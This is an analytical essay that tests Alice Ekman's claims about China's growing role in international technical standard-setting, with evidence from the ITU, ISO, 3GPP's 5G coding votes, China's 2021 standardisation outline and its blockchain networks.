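# Alice Ekman on China's push into international technology standard-setting bodies

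## Technical standards, the bodies that write them, and Alice Ekman's work on China

Alice Ekman is a French specialist in Chinese foreign policy at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's think tank on foreign and security affairs. Since 2019 she has argued, in studies of other subjects, that China is gaining influence over the technical standards behind new digital technologies. Her argument consists of three claims: the Chinese state and Chinese firms act together, building a technology first lets China write the rules for it, and partner countries give China influence over standards abroad. How far each claim can hold depends on how standards are made, which differs considerably between standards bodies.

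### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a set level of quality or safety. For example, standards fix the dimensions of a shipping container and the signals that pass between a phone and a mast. Most standards are voluntary. Voo and Creemers observe in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) that the large number of organisations writing standards makes the digital field particularly complex.

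A formal standard is a specification that has passed the approval procedure of a standards body, an organisation in which governments, national institutes or firms draft and approve standards. A de facto standard prevails because many people use it, and it can later become a formal one. Adobe released the PDF document format in 1993, and offices around the world were already using it when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved it in 2008, so its committee had little left to decide about the basic design.

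The most obvious reason to care who writes a standard is money. If a firm patents a way of encoding a radio signal and its engineers persuade a working group to put that method into a mobile standard, nobody can build a compliant phone without using the patent, and every phone maker owes the firm a royalty. Lawyers call such a patent standard-essential. Holders usually promise to license these patents on fair terms, but they still collect royalties. *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, centres its case for concern on the economic advantage to patent holders, while acknowledging that international standards are not binding.

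Voluntary technical standards can come close to binding in practice. World Trade Organization rules require governments, with some exceptions, to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, and regulators routinely cite voluntary standards in compulsory rules. A firm whose product already meets the standard can then sell it immediately, while competitors whose products don't must redesign and retest them.

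Design choices are also hard to undo. A city that has bought thousands of cameras built to one specification will want the next thousand to match, and so will the suppliers of their software. StandICT.eu's *Geopolitics of ICT Standardisation* (2024), a set of training slides from an EU-funded project, lists this lock-in and the values that a design can carry among the reasons standards have become a geopolitical issue. A network protocol, for instance, may determine whether an operator can trace every message to a named user. Rühlig (2023), in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, testimony to a US congressional commission, distinguished four risks of technological dependence on China: to supply chains, national security, norms and competitiveness. Royalties fall under competitiveness, while a specification for surveillance cameras could plausibly affect all four.

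### Who drafts and who votes

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its members are states, 193 of them according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2021). They meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, and a 48-member Council governs in between. Companies, industry associations and universities can pay to join the ITU's standardisation sector, where their engineers draft texts in study groups alongside ministry officials.

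The ITU approves texts in one of two ways. Routine technical texts go out for a four-week comment period, in which both companies and states can object, and pass if nobody raises a point of substance. Texts with policy or regulatory consequences go to governments. At least 70 per cent of the governments that reply to a consultation must agree to put the text up for decision, and the study group can then approve it only if no member state present opposes it. Governments therefore have more scope to promote or block a text at the ITU than at the other bodies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents China there.

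ISO and the older International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, each have one member per country, a national standards body. Many of these are private associations, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. China's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). Experts nominated by the national bodies draft standards in technical committees, and one national body runs each committee's secretariat. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, so China's counts as much as the Netherlands', and the EU's 27 member states can easily outvote China when they agree.

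Countries therefore exert their real influence earlier, during drafting. A July 2025 report on Chinese standardisation by Clingendael, a Dutch foreign-policy institute, treats secretariats as the most important posts because whoever holds one helps set the agenda. But secretariats are supposed to act neutrally, and a country that holds many also pays for a lot of administration. Clingendael also counts about 870 Chinese mirror committees, domestic groups that each follow one international committee and settle the national position before a vote. By 2012, China held one of the six permanent seats on ISO's twenty-member council, according to an account from the École de Paris du management.

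The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of seven regional and national standards organisations, wrote the specifications for 4G and 5G mobile networks. Its partners include ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States and CCSA in China. A firm joins through one of the seven and sends its own engineers to the working groups, which look for consensus. If they cannot reach it, they can vote, with one vote for each member and a threshold of 71 per cent of the votes cast. The partner organisations then publish the specifications as their own standards. Public agencies and research institutes can join too, but states are not members in their own right, so a government that wants something from 3GPP has to work mainly through firms. Whether Beijing steers Chinese firms in this way is disputed.

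The ITU comes in again at the end of this process, when it officially recognizes a new generation of mobile technology. Clingendael reports that in September 2024 the ITU approved three Chinese proposals on 6G as candidate frameworks for further study. A finished 6G standard is still a long way off, and 3GPP will do the detailed engineering.

### How much China takes part

Clingendael's figures for ISO, as of March 2025, compare how many technical committees a country takes part in with how many secretariats it holds.

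| Country | Committees | Secretariats |
|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |
| Netherlands | 454 | 10 |

China takes part in more committees than any other country, but it ranked third in secretariats, just behind the United States and far behind Germany. Newer figures appear in *China Standardization* (2026), a presentation dated 28 April from SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, a project through which the EU and the European standards bodies follow Chinese policy. The presentation cites Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization, as saying that China held 104 secretariats in early 2026, which would put it fourth in the world, and had more than 14,000 experts in ISO work, the most of any country. That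 the total is higher but the rank is lower suggests that the two sources count secretariats slightly differently, so the difference between the earlier figure of 90 and 104 is poor evidence of growth in a single year.

According to Li's figures, the United States has held senior leadership roles in ISO eight times as often as China, Germany six times as often and Japan five times as often. Fuchs (2024), in *Cooperation and Contestation*, likewise says that rich industrial countries hold most leadership positions in ISO and IEC committees, and calls the system's openness more an aspiration than a fact.

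The available count for the ITU dates from 2019, when Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea together, according to Clingendael. Clingendael also found that China has raised its proposals to ISO and IEC by 20 per cent a year since 2020. Volume is a doubtful measure, however. Chinese authorities reward firms for leading the development of standards, and practitioners told Clingendael that the many submissions do not always bring technical quality and sometimes slow the committees down. Neither set of figures covers 3GPP, which is a serious gap because the argument about Chinese influence has been loudest over mobile networks.

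### China Standards 2035 and the outline of 2021

Western commentary most often attaches the name China Standards 2035 to Chinese ambitions, but China Standards 2035 was a research project. The Standardization Administration and the quality-inspection authority of the time initiated it, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering held the kick-off meeting on 1 March 2018, according to USITO's *CAE Commences Research on China Standards 2035*, a notice from an American technology trade group in Beijing. The academy planned to finish within two years. Its researchers divided the work into four subjects: the position and goals of a standards strategy, the standards system and ways of evaluating it, standards for "high-quality development", and standards that serve both civilian and military users. SESEC (2019) described the project at the time as research on which China could base a later strategy.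 The researchers expected to assemble their conclusions by the end of January 2020.

China Standards 2035 remained a study, not an adopted plan with targets that officials had to meet. Later accounts often blur this distinction. For example, CKN's *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (2025), a summary of the Clingendael report, credits "initiatives such as 'China Standards 2035'" with having aligned Chinese firms, state institutions and diplomacy.

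The adopted document came on 10 October 2021, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Standardization Development Outline. The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022) calls it the first official statement of China's ambitions for standards in the coming decade. Most of it concerns domestic matters, from crop farming to care for the elderly. In the translation CSET's *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), from a research centre at Georgetown University, the goals for 2025 include four numbers:

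- an average time of less than 18 months to write a national standard
- a conversion rate of more than 85 per cent for international standards, meaning the share that China takes over into its own
- more than 50 national bases for innovation in technical standards
- a share of more than 50 per cent for standards research in key technology programmes

Translators disagree about the last item. In SESEC's translation, *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), the figure seems to refer to the results of such programmes' research on standards.

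None of the four numerical targets concerns Chinese standards abroad. The one international target measures how many foreign-made rules China adopts at home. The drafters expressed the ambition to shape international standards in general language about cooperation and about domestic and international work that reinforce each other. They were more specific about technologies. They ordered standards research in artificial intelligence, quantum information and biotechnology. For other technologies, including blockchain and big data, they wanted research, standard-writing and industrial promotion to happen together. They foresaw a system by 2035 that is driven by the market, guided by the government and centred on enterprises.

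Four and a half years later, the record is mixed. SESEC's 2026 review found that China had met most of the 2025 targets, largely because officials had to meet performance indicators. The adoption rate for international standards now exceeds 94 per cent. The shift towards the market has gone much less well. SESEC still describes the system as strongly government-controlled. In a survey of 1,533 specialised smaller firms, which the government holds up as leaders in their niches, more than half had never helped write a national standard. Ministries also compete with each other. In 2026 the industry ministry set up 13 technical committees of its own, including one on artificial intelligence, although a national committee on the subject already existed.

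Since December 2025, Chinese authorities have cancelled several schemes for rewarding and assessing firms and innovation bases, and around 5,000 associations may lose the right to issue standards. SESEC expects China to put somewhat less emphasis on standardisation for a while, with "potentially reduced ambition", because of the economy and geopolitical uncertainty, but still regards international influence as a long-term priority for China. This forecast comes from a single well-placed observer and is hard to reconcile with the picture of a steadily accelerating campaign.

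### Ekman's studies

Ekman has been Senior Analyst in charge of the Asia portfolio at the EUISS since September 2019, according to her profile page there, *Alice Ekman*. The institute was still reporting her interviews around the time of Donald Trump's second-term visit to Beijing. She previously headed China research at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) in Paris. Her books include *Rouge vif* (2020), on the Chinese communist ideal, and *Dernier vol pour Pékin* (2022). Three shorter works matter most for standards. *China's Smart Cities* (December 2019), researched at Ifri in partnership with the consultancy Capgemini, covers Chinese exports of networked cameras, sensors and data systems for cities. *China's blockchain and cryptocurrency ambitions* (July 2021), an EUISS brief, covers the digital yuan and blockchain, a technology for shared and tamper-resistant records.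 *China and the Battle of Coalitions* (May 2022) follows China's efforts to win governments' support for its positions in multilateral bodies.

These works discuss standards as part of larger arguments. The smart-city study includes them among several areas where Chinese and Western cities may diverge, and the blockchain brief treats them as one source of first-mover advantage, the gain from building a technology before others do. The coalition study is relevant because voting in the ITU and ISO is by country, so friendly governments could help China there. Ifri's January 2020 study of Chinese standard-setting, *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization*, is by John Seaman, not Ekman. Ekman does not mention China Standards 2035, 3GPP, ISO or IEC in the smart-city study or the blockchain brief, and a search for direct statements by her elsewhere, in interviews or in connection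 with *Rouge vif*, found none.

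## Whether the Chinese state and Chinese firms act together on standards

Ekman argues that the Chinese state and Chinese firms act together, based on her 2019 study of smart cities, which covers what China builds at home and sells abroad. The evidence on whether they also act together in the standards bodies is thinner and more mixed.

### The smart-city package

Ekman writes that Beijing made smart cities a national priority in 2012 and that its strong role in the economy lets it support and coordinate Chinese suppliers, both private and state-owned. A foreign city can then buy a complete package of cameras, 5G network, cloud storage and software that work together. The central government supervises the promotion of these systems abroad, while the buyer is often a local government with little capacity to judge the security risks. Ekman also expects the first sale to lead to others, since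 a city will tend to add services from the same supplier or a compatible one.

Ekman's domestic evidence begins with China's pilot smart cities. By official count, there were more than 500 in January 2019, more than in any other country. The housing ministry named pilot cities in 2013 and left local governments to carry out the plans, whereas in France mayors have launched such projects themselves. Ekman also documents close links between technology firms and the police. The company Number 1 Community sells face-recognition gates that let residents into their buildings faster, and the police receive the photographs. Inspur, a large cloud-computing firm, advertises its "Safe City" system as a tool for public security departments. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires individuals and institutions to help the intelligence services on request.

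Huawei signed a $1 billion deal with the Uzbek government in April 2019 to improve surveillance, and it has supplied systems to the Kenyan police and the Saudi interior ministry. The number of countries using Huawei's smart-city technology rose from 20 to 40 between 2014 and 2017, according to an estimate for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, that was based on the company's own website.

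The evidence clearly shows that the state promotes smart-city exports, through trade fairs, training courses for foreign officials and a China-Africa action plan that mentions smart cities by name. The links to the police are also well documented. But one company, Huawei, holds most of the foreign contracts, and none of the examples shows a ministry putting together a package from several suppliers. Ekman infers that coordination from the state's general role in the economy.

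Ekman acknowledged that the official counts are hard to verify, that most projects in China and elsewhere were still pilots, and that bureaucratic obstacles seemed to be preventing a uniform surveillance network even inside China. Kyrgyzstan turned down a $60 million Huawei project in March 2018 and chose a Russian supplier, Vega. Inspur formed a smart-city alliance with IBM, Cisco and Ericsson in 2017, which fits poorly with the idea of an all-Chinese package, although Ekman thought further such alliances unlikely given the tension between Washington and Beijing.

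Capgemini, Ifri's partner in the study, sells cloud and digital services, so it has a commercial interest in how European governments see Chinese suppliers. The study carries a notice that the opinions are the author's alone, and nothing in the text suggests otherwise.

Calzati (2024), in *A Modulated Approach to Digital Sovereignty*, compared a Huawei laboratory for smart-city products in Johannesburg with a similar centre in Cagliari, Sardinia. He worked from documents and press releases, and Huawei did not respond to his requests for interviews. He found no South African partners in Johannesburg, but only four of the twelve partner companies he describes were Chinese. The others came from Europe and the United States. In Cagliari, Huawei worked with a public research centre and several Italian firms on a platform built from open-source software, while keeping ownership of the network that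 carried the data. Huawei seems to choose its partners to suit the place, and they do not have to be Chinese. This counts against the idea that Beijing coordinates the package, but it does little to weaken Ekman's worry about dependence on the first supplier.

Calzati also describes a local government that was harder to win over than Ekman's account would suggest. The Chinese developer Zendai wanted to turn Modderfontein, a district east of Johannesburg, into a smart city with luxury housing and offices. The municipality demanded at least 5,000 affordable homes, and the plan collapsed. But the dispute was about housing, which a city council understands much better than network security.

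### From exports to standards bodies

Ekman does not describe how Chinese delegates draft or vote in any standards body, and she mentions the ITU only in a footnote quoting the China-Africa action plan. Her account of exports supports the idea of a Chinese bloc in standards work only if one assumes that firms that sell together also vote together.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Chinese suppliers that bid together for a city contract all get paid if the city signs, but in a working group they may be rivals, because each wants its own patents in the specification. A Chinese phone maker that must pay royalties either way has no obvious commercial reason to prefer Huawei's patents to those of Qualcomm, the American chip designer. So frequent agreement among Chinese firms proves little. The informative cases are those in which a firm's own interest conflicted with the supposed national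 interest. One arose in 2016 at 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards.

### The 5G coding votes

A radio signal picks up errors on its way to a phone. Channel coding adds extra bits, calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect and correct those errors. In the second half of 2016, 3GPP had to choose codes for two 5G broadband channels, the data channel, which carries what users send and receive, and the control channel, which carries the instructions that manage the connection. According to a reconstruction by TechNode (2018), a news site on Chinese technology, there were three candidates. Qualcomm led the support for low-density parity-check codes (LDPC), Huawei for polar codes, and LG and NEC for turbo codes.

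At the October meeting in Lisbon, members voted on a code for the data channel and could choose combinations of codes. Only Huawei voted for polar codes alone. Lenovo, the Chinese computer and phone maker, voted for LDPC alone, and most Chinese manufacturers preferred LDPC and polar codes together. LDPC won. In November, members voted on the control channel. Lenovo supported polar codes, and they won.

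Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, later gave a slightly different account. According to China Policy's short briefing *global 5G standards*, Huang said many other Chinese firms had also backed LDPC in Lisbon. Both accounts can be true if Huang was counting votes for the combination. Huang added that, between the two meetings, Lenovo and Huawei had discussed their differences.

If the government had told Chinese firms to support Huawei in Lisbon, they ignored it. They also had respectable technical reasons to hesitate. In 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a paper submitted at the Lisbon meeting, Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, which nobody had yet used in a commercial product. But most Chinese manufacturers chose an option that would have kept Huawei's code in the standard. We can't tell from the vote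 alone whether this was a favour to Huawei or an ordinary compromise.

The November vote is better evidence for Ekman's view. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, wrote in 2018 that the company had built up very little technical support for polar codes and had chosen them with the country's industry in mind. His account comes close to showing a firm setting aside its own technical position for a national one. But Liu was writing while many Chinese internet users were calling Lenovo a traitor, so he had a strong reason to make the decision sound patriotic.

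Polar codes do not appear to have been a bad choice for 5G. In the 3GPP discussions on 6G, Ericsson, Nokia, LG and NEC are considering them for larger control messages, as are Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO. Ericsson, LG and NEC were among the firms that had objected in Lisbon. Engineers tend to keep what already works, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh endorsement would be.

### The outcry over Lenovo

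The votes had been public since 2016, but hardly anyone outside the industry cared until 9 May 2018, when a post about them spread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The United States had just barred the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from buying American components. Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) reports that online posts accused Lenovo of "selling out China". Liu replied on 16 May in an open letter, also signed by Lenovo's chairman. He said the decision to back Huawei followed two principles, protecting the company's interests and safeguarding the development of the nation and its industry. He also said he and Huawei's founder agreed that Chinese companies should be united.

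*Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), a report from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, takes Liu to mean that he would decide according to what the Chinese government wanted. The letter does not go that far in the news reports, where Liu talks about the company, the industry and the country but mentions no instruction from officials. The official press did not lead the attack on Lenovo. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary defending the company, and *China Daily* ran another, which called the votes purely technical discussions. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports that nearly 100 companies and their founders took Lenovo's side, among them Jack Ma of Alibaba, who objected to "pinning political labels" on competitors.

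The outcry came a year and a half after the votes, so it cannot explain why Lenovo switched, but it may well have affected later votes. CircleID (2018), an opinion post written during the row, claimed that Chinese companies were now working together closely under public pressure. Delegates who know that a vote against Huawei could later damage their own company's reputation at home could side with Huawei without a government order. From outside, this would look like state coordination, and it would be harder to deal with because there would be no instruction to expose.

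CircleID quotes a Chinese trade publication that put China's share of the voting power in 3GPP at just over 23 per cent. A proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast to pass, so blocking one takes more than 29 per cent. With 23 per cent, a united Chinese bloc could not pass a proposal alone, and could block one only with a few allies or if enough other members stayed away. Formal votes are also rare, and ITIF counted only five technical votes in the two years to July 2021, one of which was cancelled.

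### Contributions and reports of pressure

3GPP settles most questions without voting, so written contributions, which propose additions or changes to a specification, matter more than votes. ITIF cites 2019 data showing that Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G, the most of any company, and that 30 per cent had been approved. Ericsson had submitted 15,072, with 34 per cent approved, and Qualcomm and Nokia each had 33 per cent approved. Huawei's approval rate was slightly lower than its rivals', whereas one would expect it to be higher if Chinese firms were pushing its texts through regardless of merit.

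Leadership posts don't show Chinese dominance either. ITIF found that Chinese-affiliated companies had held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs in 3GPP's groups on services and system design since 2011, while North American ones had held 5 chairs and 50 vice-chairs. None of these totals shows whether Chinese firms support each other's proposals, and nobody seems to have published a systematic study of that.

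The strongest single piece of evidence for coordinated voting is a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings were told they had to vote for Huawei's proposal, which would be a plain breach of the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) cite the report in their Carnegie Endowment article, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, but tentatively conclude that such cases are exceptions. American standards professionals told them so in private. They also note that the bloc votes reported in the media tend to happen in bodies with government members, such as the ITU.

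Their other evidence comes from comments that American business groups sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan 2021) reviews the fifteen relevant submissions. Three alleged that Chinese participants were unfairly influencing procedures, and only one of those described an actual incident. Fifteen is a small number, and companies with business in China may prefer not to complain in public, as Feldgoise and Sheehan acknowledge. The submissions are decent evidence that American industry did not regard cheating as its main problem, but they reveal little about how often it happens.

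### What the subsidies pay for

Local, provincial and national programmes in China pay companies for submitting proposals to international standards bodies, and according to Fuchs, the authorities also set numerical targets for submissions. Public money also supports standards work outside China. The United States planned to spend $1.24 billion on NIST in 2023, according to Rühlig, and twelve of the fifteen American commenters wanted the US government to subsidise companies' participation. By one estimate, a company spends about $300,000 a year on one engineer who writes proposals and travels to meetings.

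However, paying companies per proposal is an odd way to run a coordinated campaign, because it rewards them for submitting anything, regardless of its content or whether it helps other Chinese firms. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe the result at the ITU, where Chinese participants are said to make dozens of weak proposals and some American companies have stopped attending. Their absence benefits the participants who remain, but it is hard to believe that anyone planned it.

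State support for drafting proposals could matter more. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that the people who write the early drafts often have an outsized influence on the final standard, and Chinese state funding and technical staff help firms prepare strong drafts. This breaks no rules, but it means the state can help decide which technologies are backed by well-prepared proposals, even if it never tells anyone how to vote.

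### State-led or industry-led

The best argument against Ekman's reading, as applied to standards, is that the Chinese state cannot run the effort and knows it. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, by Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021), notes that the official outline of 2021 calls for industry to play a larger role and for market actors to write a larger share of standards. They think Beijing means it, because no government employs enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs. The change had begun earlier. For decades, Chinese standards came only from institutions under ministries or local governments, and many were compulsory. Rühlig reports that reforms launched in 2015 cut the number of compulsory national standards by about 75 per cent. When the China Standards 2035 researchers recommended going further, ministries and local standards bureaus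 resisted because they would have lost power. If the government cannot get its own ministries to agree on who writes standards, it will struggle to direct delegates across hundreds of technical committees.

Fuchs and Eaton (2022), in *Diffusion of Practice*, give another reason why Chinese participants might behave much like everyone else. They interviewed people involved in the German-Chinese partnership on standards for networked manufacturing, and argue that China uses it to learn how experienced members work. Latecomers to standard-setting face both formal barriers and informal ones, such as language and not knowing which standards already exist. The German side wanted to draw China into the existing bodies and secure access to the Chinese market. One German expert told Fuchs in 2020 that Chinese participants had begun to share ideas they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

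The state still plays a part, however. Sheehan and colleagues themselves see the larger role for firms as a way to strengthen a state-centred system, at a time when the party is tightening its control over technology companies. They also expect the new prizes and subsidies to create incentives for collusion. Eaton argues in *Practice diffusion* that China sees mastering established practice as a way to gain influence in the existing bodies, and that it has also begun to spread its own practice abroad to prepare for a system centred on China.

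Clingendael argues most firmly that the state and firms coordinate. It cites New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol that Huawei led at the ITU in 2019, as a sign of growing coordination between Huawei, ZTE and state-linked institutes, although the proposal failed. The China Automotive Chip Alliance may be a better example. The industry ministry set it up in 2024 to bring together Chinese carmakers, chip makers and state-affiliated research bodies. Its main purpose is to reduce imports, but Clingendael thinks it probably also helps its members coordinate on standards. The alliance is a plausible channel between the state and competing firms, and Ekman's claim depends on links of this kind, but the evidence so far shows only that it probably helps with such coordination.

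I would put more weight on the state's control over money and priorities than on its control over votes.

### Evidence that would settle the question

3GPP's records would allow a much better test than the Lenovo story. A researcher could count how often Lenovo, Xiaomi, OPPO and the Chinese network operators support Huawei's proposals, and compare this with how often foreign firms with similar products and patents do. Without that comparison, agreement between Chinese firms could simply reflect their similar businesses. Comparing the years before and after May 2018 would show whether the outcry made dissent rarer. 3GPP holds few formal votes, so most of the evidence would have to come from the lists of companies that sign each proposal.

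For other bodies, Sheehan and Feldgoise suggest surveying standards professionals to find out how often manipulation is attempted, where, and whether it works. Several Chinese reward schemes have been cancelled since December 2025, which allows a separate test of the subsidies' effect. If Chinese submissions now fall and a larger share of them succeeds, the payments were probably producing much of the volume. Finding out whether the state directs votes would require delegates who received instructions to say who issued them. An order from a ministry would support Ekman's claim far more than a phone call from Huawei.

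## Whether building first lets China write the rules: the case of blockchain

Ekman's second claim, which does not depend on Chinese firms voting together, is that building infrastructure first would give China an advantage in setting the rules. In her smart-city study, she argues that a city tends to stay with its first supplier because its systems have to exchange data. In her July 2021 blockchain brief, she adds that a country whose infrastructure others already use may go on to write the rules for it.

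Either step can fail. Buyers stay with their first supplier only if switching is expensive. It can be very expensive in cases like Tanzania's, where a Chinese firm built a national broadband network that works only with Huawei equipment, according to *China's Blockchain Playbook* (2025), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The second step requires users outside the builder's own country, which the PDF format had before ISO approved it. Other countries' delegates have little reason to copy a system that is popular in China but rare elsewhere.

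### From an open ledger to a controlled one

A blockchain is a record of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers called nodes. The nodes group new entries into blocks, and each block includes a short code calculated from the block before it. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match and the other nodes reject the altered copy.

On an open blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can run a node and no single operator can remove an entry. The owner of a permissioned blockchain decides who may join, read the record and add to it. This can suit banks or customs offices, which want to know who else is taking part and be able to correct mistakes.

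Open blockchains were awkward for Chinese censors. In 2018 a student at Peking University used Ethereum to publish criticism of a sexual harassment and suicide case from 1998, and the authorities could not delete it. In January 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules that forced blockchain platforms to collect data on their users and let the authorities see it.

Ekman also describes EOS, a blockchain that the Chinese government favoured. Only representatives elected by its users can verify transactions or decide on updates. In practice, 21 main nodes approved everything, and 12 of them were in China, where the government could more easily put pressure on them. Since users elect the nodes, that majority was not necessarily permanent.

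In an emergency, operators of the systems that Beijing promotes can even roll back data, reverse transactions or shut the whole system down. Ekman remarks that some may wonder whether such systems still count as blockchain.

China gave up a large lead in Bitcoin, the best-known open blockchain, because it could not control the technology. The brief mentions this loss but does not treat it as evidence against its own forecast. In April 2020 China had more than 60 per cent of the world's capacity for mining bitcoin, the computing work that adds new blocks to the Bitcoin record, while the United States and Russia each had less than 10 per cent. In May 2021 the State Council called for a crackdown on mining and trading, and China banned cryptocurrencies that year. Having done so, China cannot expect to write the rules for open blockchains, and its chance to set rules is limited to permissioned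 ones.

### From trials at home to rules abroad

Ekman first points to how many uses of blockchain China was testing. Thirty-eight banks took part in a trade-finance platform under the central bank, Shanghai used blockchain to manage data from its sensors, and police forces used it to store evidence. The army was testing digital tokens as rewards for soldiers. During the Covid-19 outbreak, Chinese developers launched more than 20 blockchain applications in two weeks. Ekman thinks a country learns more from trials like these than from studies of what the technology might do, which seems right.

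In October 2019 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that he wanted China to be a "rule-maker" on blockchain, and he linked research on standards to the country's influence abroad. According to the *People's Daily*, China had announced 3,547 blockchain patents in the first half of that year, more than in the whole of 2018 and over half of the world total. In April 2020 the government launched a national standards committee for blockchain with more than 70 researchers and experts.

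The Blockchain-based Service Network (BSN) opened for commercial use in the same month. It offers shared infrastructure on which companies can build and run blockchain applications instead of setting up their own. When Ekman wrote, it had more than 100 nodes in China and others in eight foreign cities across six continents. Organisations could add their own nodes, but a consortium of Chinese companies and a state agency would manage the network as a whole. Plans for the BSN also included a universal digital payment network to connect the digital currencies of different central banks. A test version was due in late 2021 and the finished network within five years.

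Most of these facts concern effort inside China. Only the nodes in eight foreign cities suggest a presence abroad, and a node in a city does not mean anyone there uses it. The patent total is also hard to interpret because it does not show how many patents are standard-essential. Chinese applicants filed over 90 per cent of all blockchain patents in 2023, according to CSIS, but their position in the standards bodies is much weaker.

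Ekman is also less confident in the body of the brief than in its summary, which says that China is gaining an advantage that "will be hard for competitors to overcome". In the body, she writes that several protocols were competing and none had prevailed. She thought the BSN was unlikely to appeal to everyone, partly because China Mobile, one of the companies behind it, could not operate in the United States. She expected more interest in parts of South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in the EU's neighbourhood.

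She was similarly careful about the digital yuan, the electronic version of the currency that China's central bank issues. The yuan made up about 2 per cent of the world's foreign exchange reserves, against nearly 60 per cent for the dollar, and China strictly limits how much money can cross its borders. Better technology does not change that. The body of the brief therefore forecasts a regional advantage if foreigners adopt the network. That forecast is the one worth testing, although the summary makes a bolder one.

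### Who defines the word

Ekman's main advice to the EU is to settle its own definition of blockchain, and perhaps to refuse to use the word for systems that are "non-transparent and centrally controlled". A clear definition would help member states recognise networks that could threaten their sovereignty, and would make it easier to work on digital currencies with central banks that share the EU's view. She also urges the EU to be more active in international and industry standards bodies and to develop its planned blockchain network for public services more ambitiously.

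The advice about the word continues an argument from Ekman's 2017 essay in The Asan Forum, *China and the "Definition Gap"*, which describes how Chinese diplomats increasingly use the vocabulary of liberal democracies with different meanings. One of her examples is the 2016 G20 summit in Hangzhou, where governments signed documents on fighting corruption. France's president, François Hollande, had spoken on his way there of tax evasion and corruption, but for Beijing the documents mainly served its campaign to bring fugitives back to China. Ekman warned that China could set "alternative definitions" as well as alternative standards, and proposed that like-minded countries agree on common definitions first.

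A paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) calls the essay "pioneering work". Ekman returned to the subject in January 2020 in "What if... we avoided wordplay with China?", part of *What If*, an EUISS collection of scenarios (Ekman, Fiott and colleagues, 2020). Oud and Drinhausen have since done similar work in *Decoding China*, an online dictionary that explains what 14 common terms mean in official Chinese usage.

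Blockchain fits this pattern quite well. A foreign ministry that is told a system is a blockchain may expect a record that nobody can quietly alter, and then receive one that its operator can roll back. But Europeans also work on permissioned systems. EU Cyber Direct's *The Global Rush for Standards in Blockchain* (2020) notes that the European standards organisation ETSI set up a group on permissioned distributed ledgers in 2018. If the EU refused to call any system with an owner a blockchain, it would exclude a good deal of European work. Ekman's wording is narrower because it covers only systems that are also opaque, but officials would still have to decide how much transparency is enough. A buyer would probably learn more from asking who can admit nodes, read the data and reverse an entry than from the label.

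### The network and the currency since 2021

The BSN did grow abroad. CSIS reports that by early 2025 it had nodes in more than 20 countries and that its international version was expanding in the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia. Two of these regions are on Ekman's list, so her forecast of which regions would adopt the network has held up reasonably well. It is unclear whether the adopters depend on it, because CSIS counts nodes, which are data centres that give access to the platform, and gives no figures for foreign users or applications. Its warnings about leverage over other countries concern what could happen if they came to rely on the BSN. The operators' statements are no better as evidence. The head of Red Date Technology, the private company that leads the project, predicts that within decades every information system will rely on blockchain, but his company has a commercial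 interest in the technology.

According to official figures, the trials in China have turned into regular use. Dong Jin said at the National People's Congress in March 2026 that 16 central ministries and 27 large state-owned companies had deployed Chang'an Chain, a Chinese system, and that it served more than 300,000 trading firms. Jeffrey Sze, an investor in digital assets, cites these figures in a commentary for Asia Times (2026) as proof of adoption inside Chinese institutions, not of technical supremacy. Some projects are still small. A Shenzhen platform that checks import data for banks had handled about 6,500 cases, worth some $160 million, by the end of 2025.

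Sze is much less sure about foreign use. Ethereum has a worldwide community of developers that no Chinese state-backed chain can match, and cross-border trade depends on foreign courts and partners accepting the records. He regards Hong Kong as the test case for international use, after its monetary authority signed an agreement in March 2026 to link trade data and finance with Shanghai. Hong Kong has its own legal and financial system but is part of China, so relying on it as the test case almost five years after the brief suggests that China's early start has not yet spread its design far abroad.

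The evidence on payments is even weaker. The BSN's universal payment network was originally due to be completed in 2026. CSIS's account of the BSN, written four years into that schedule, does not mention the network, which would be strange if central banks were using it widely.

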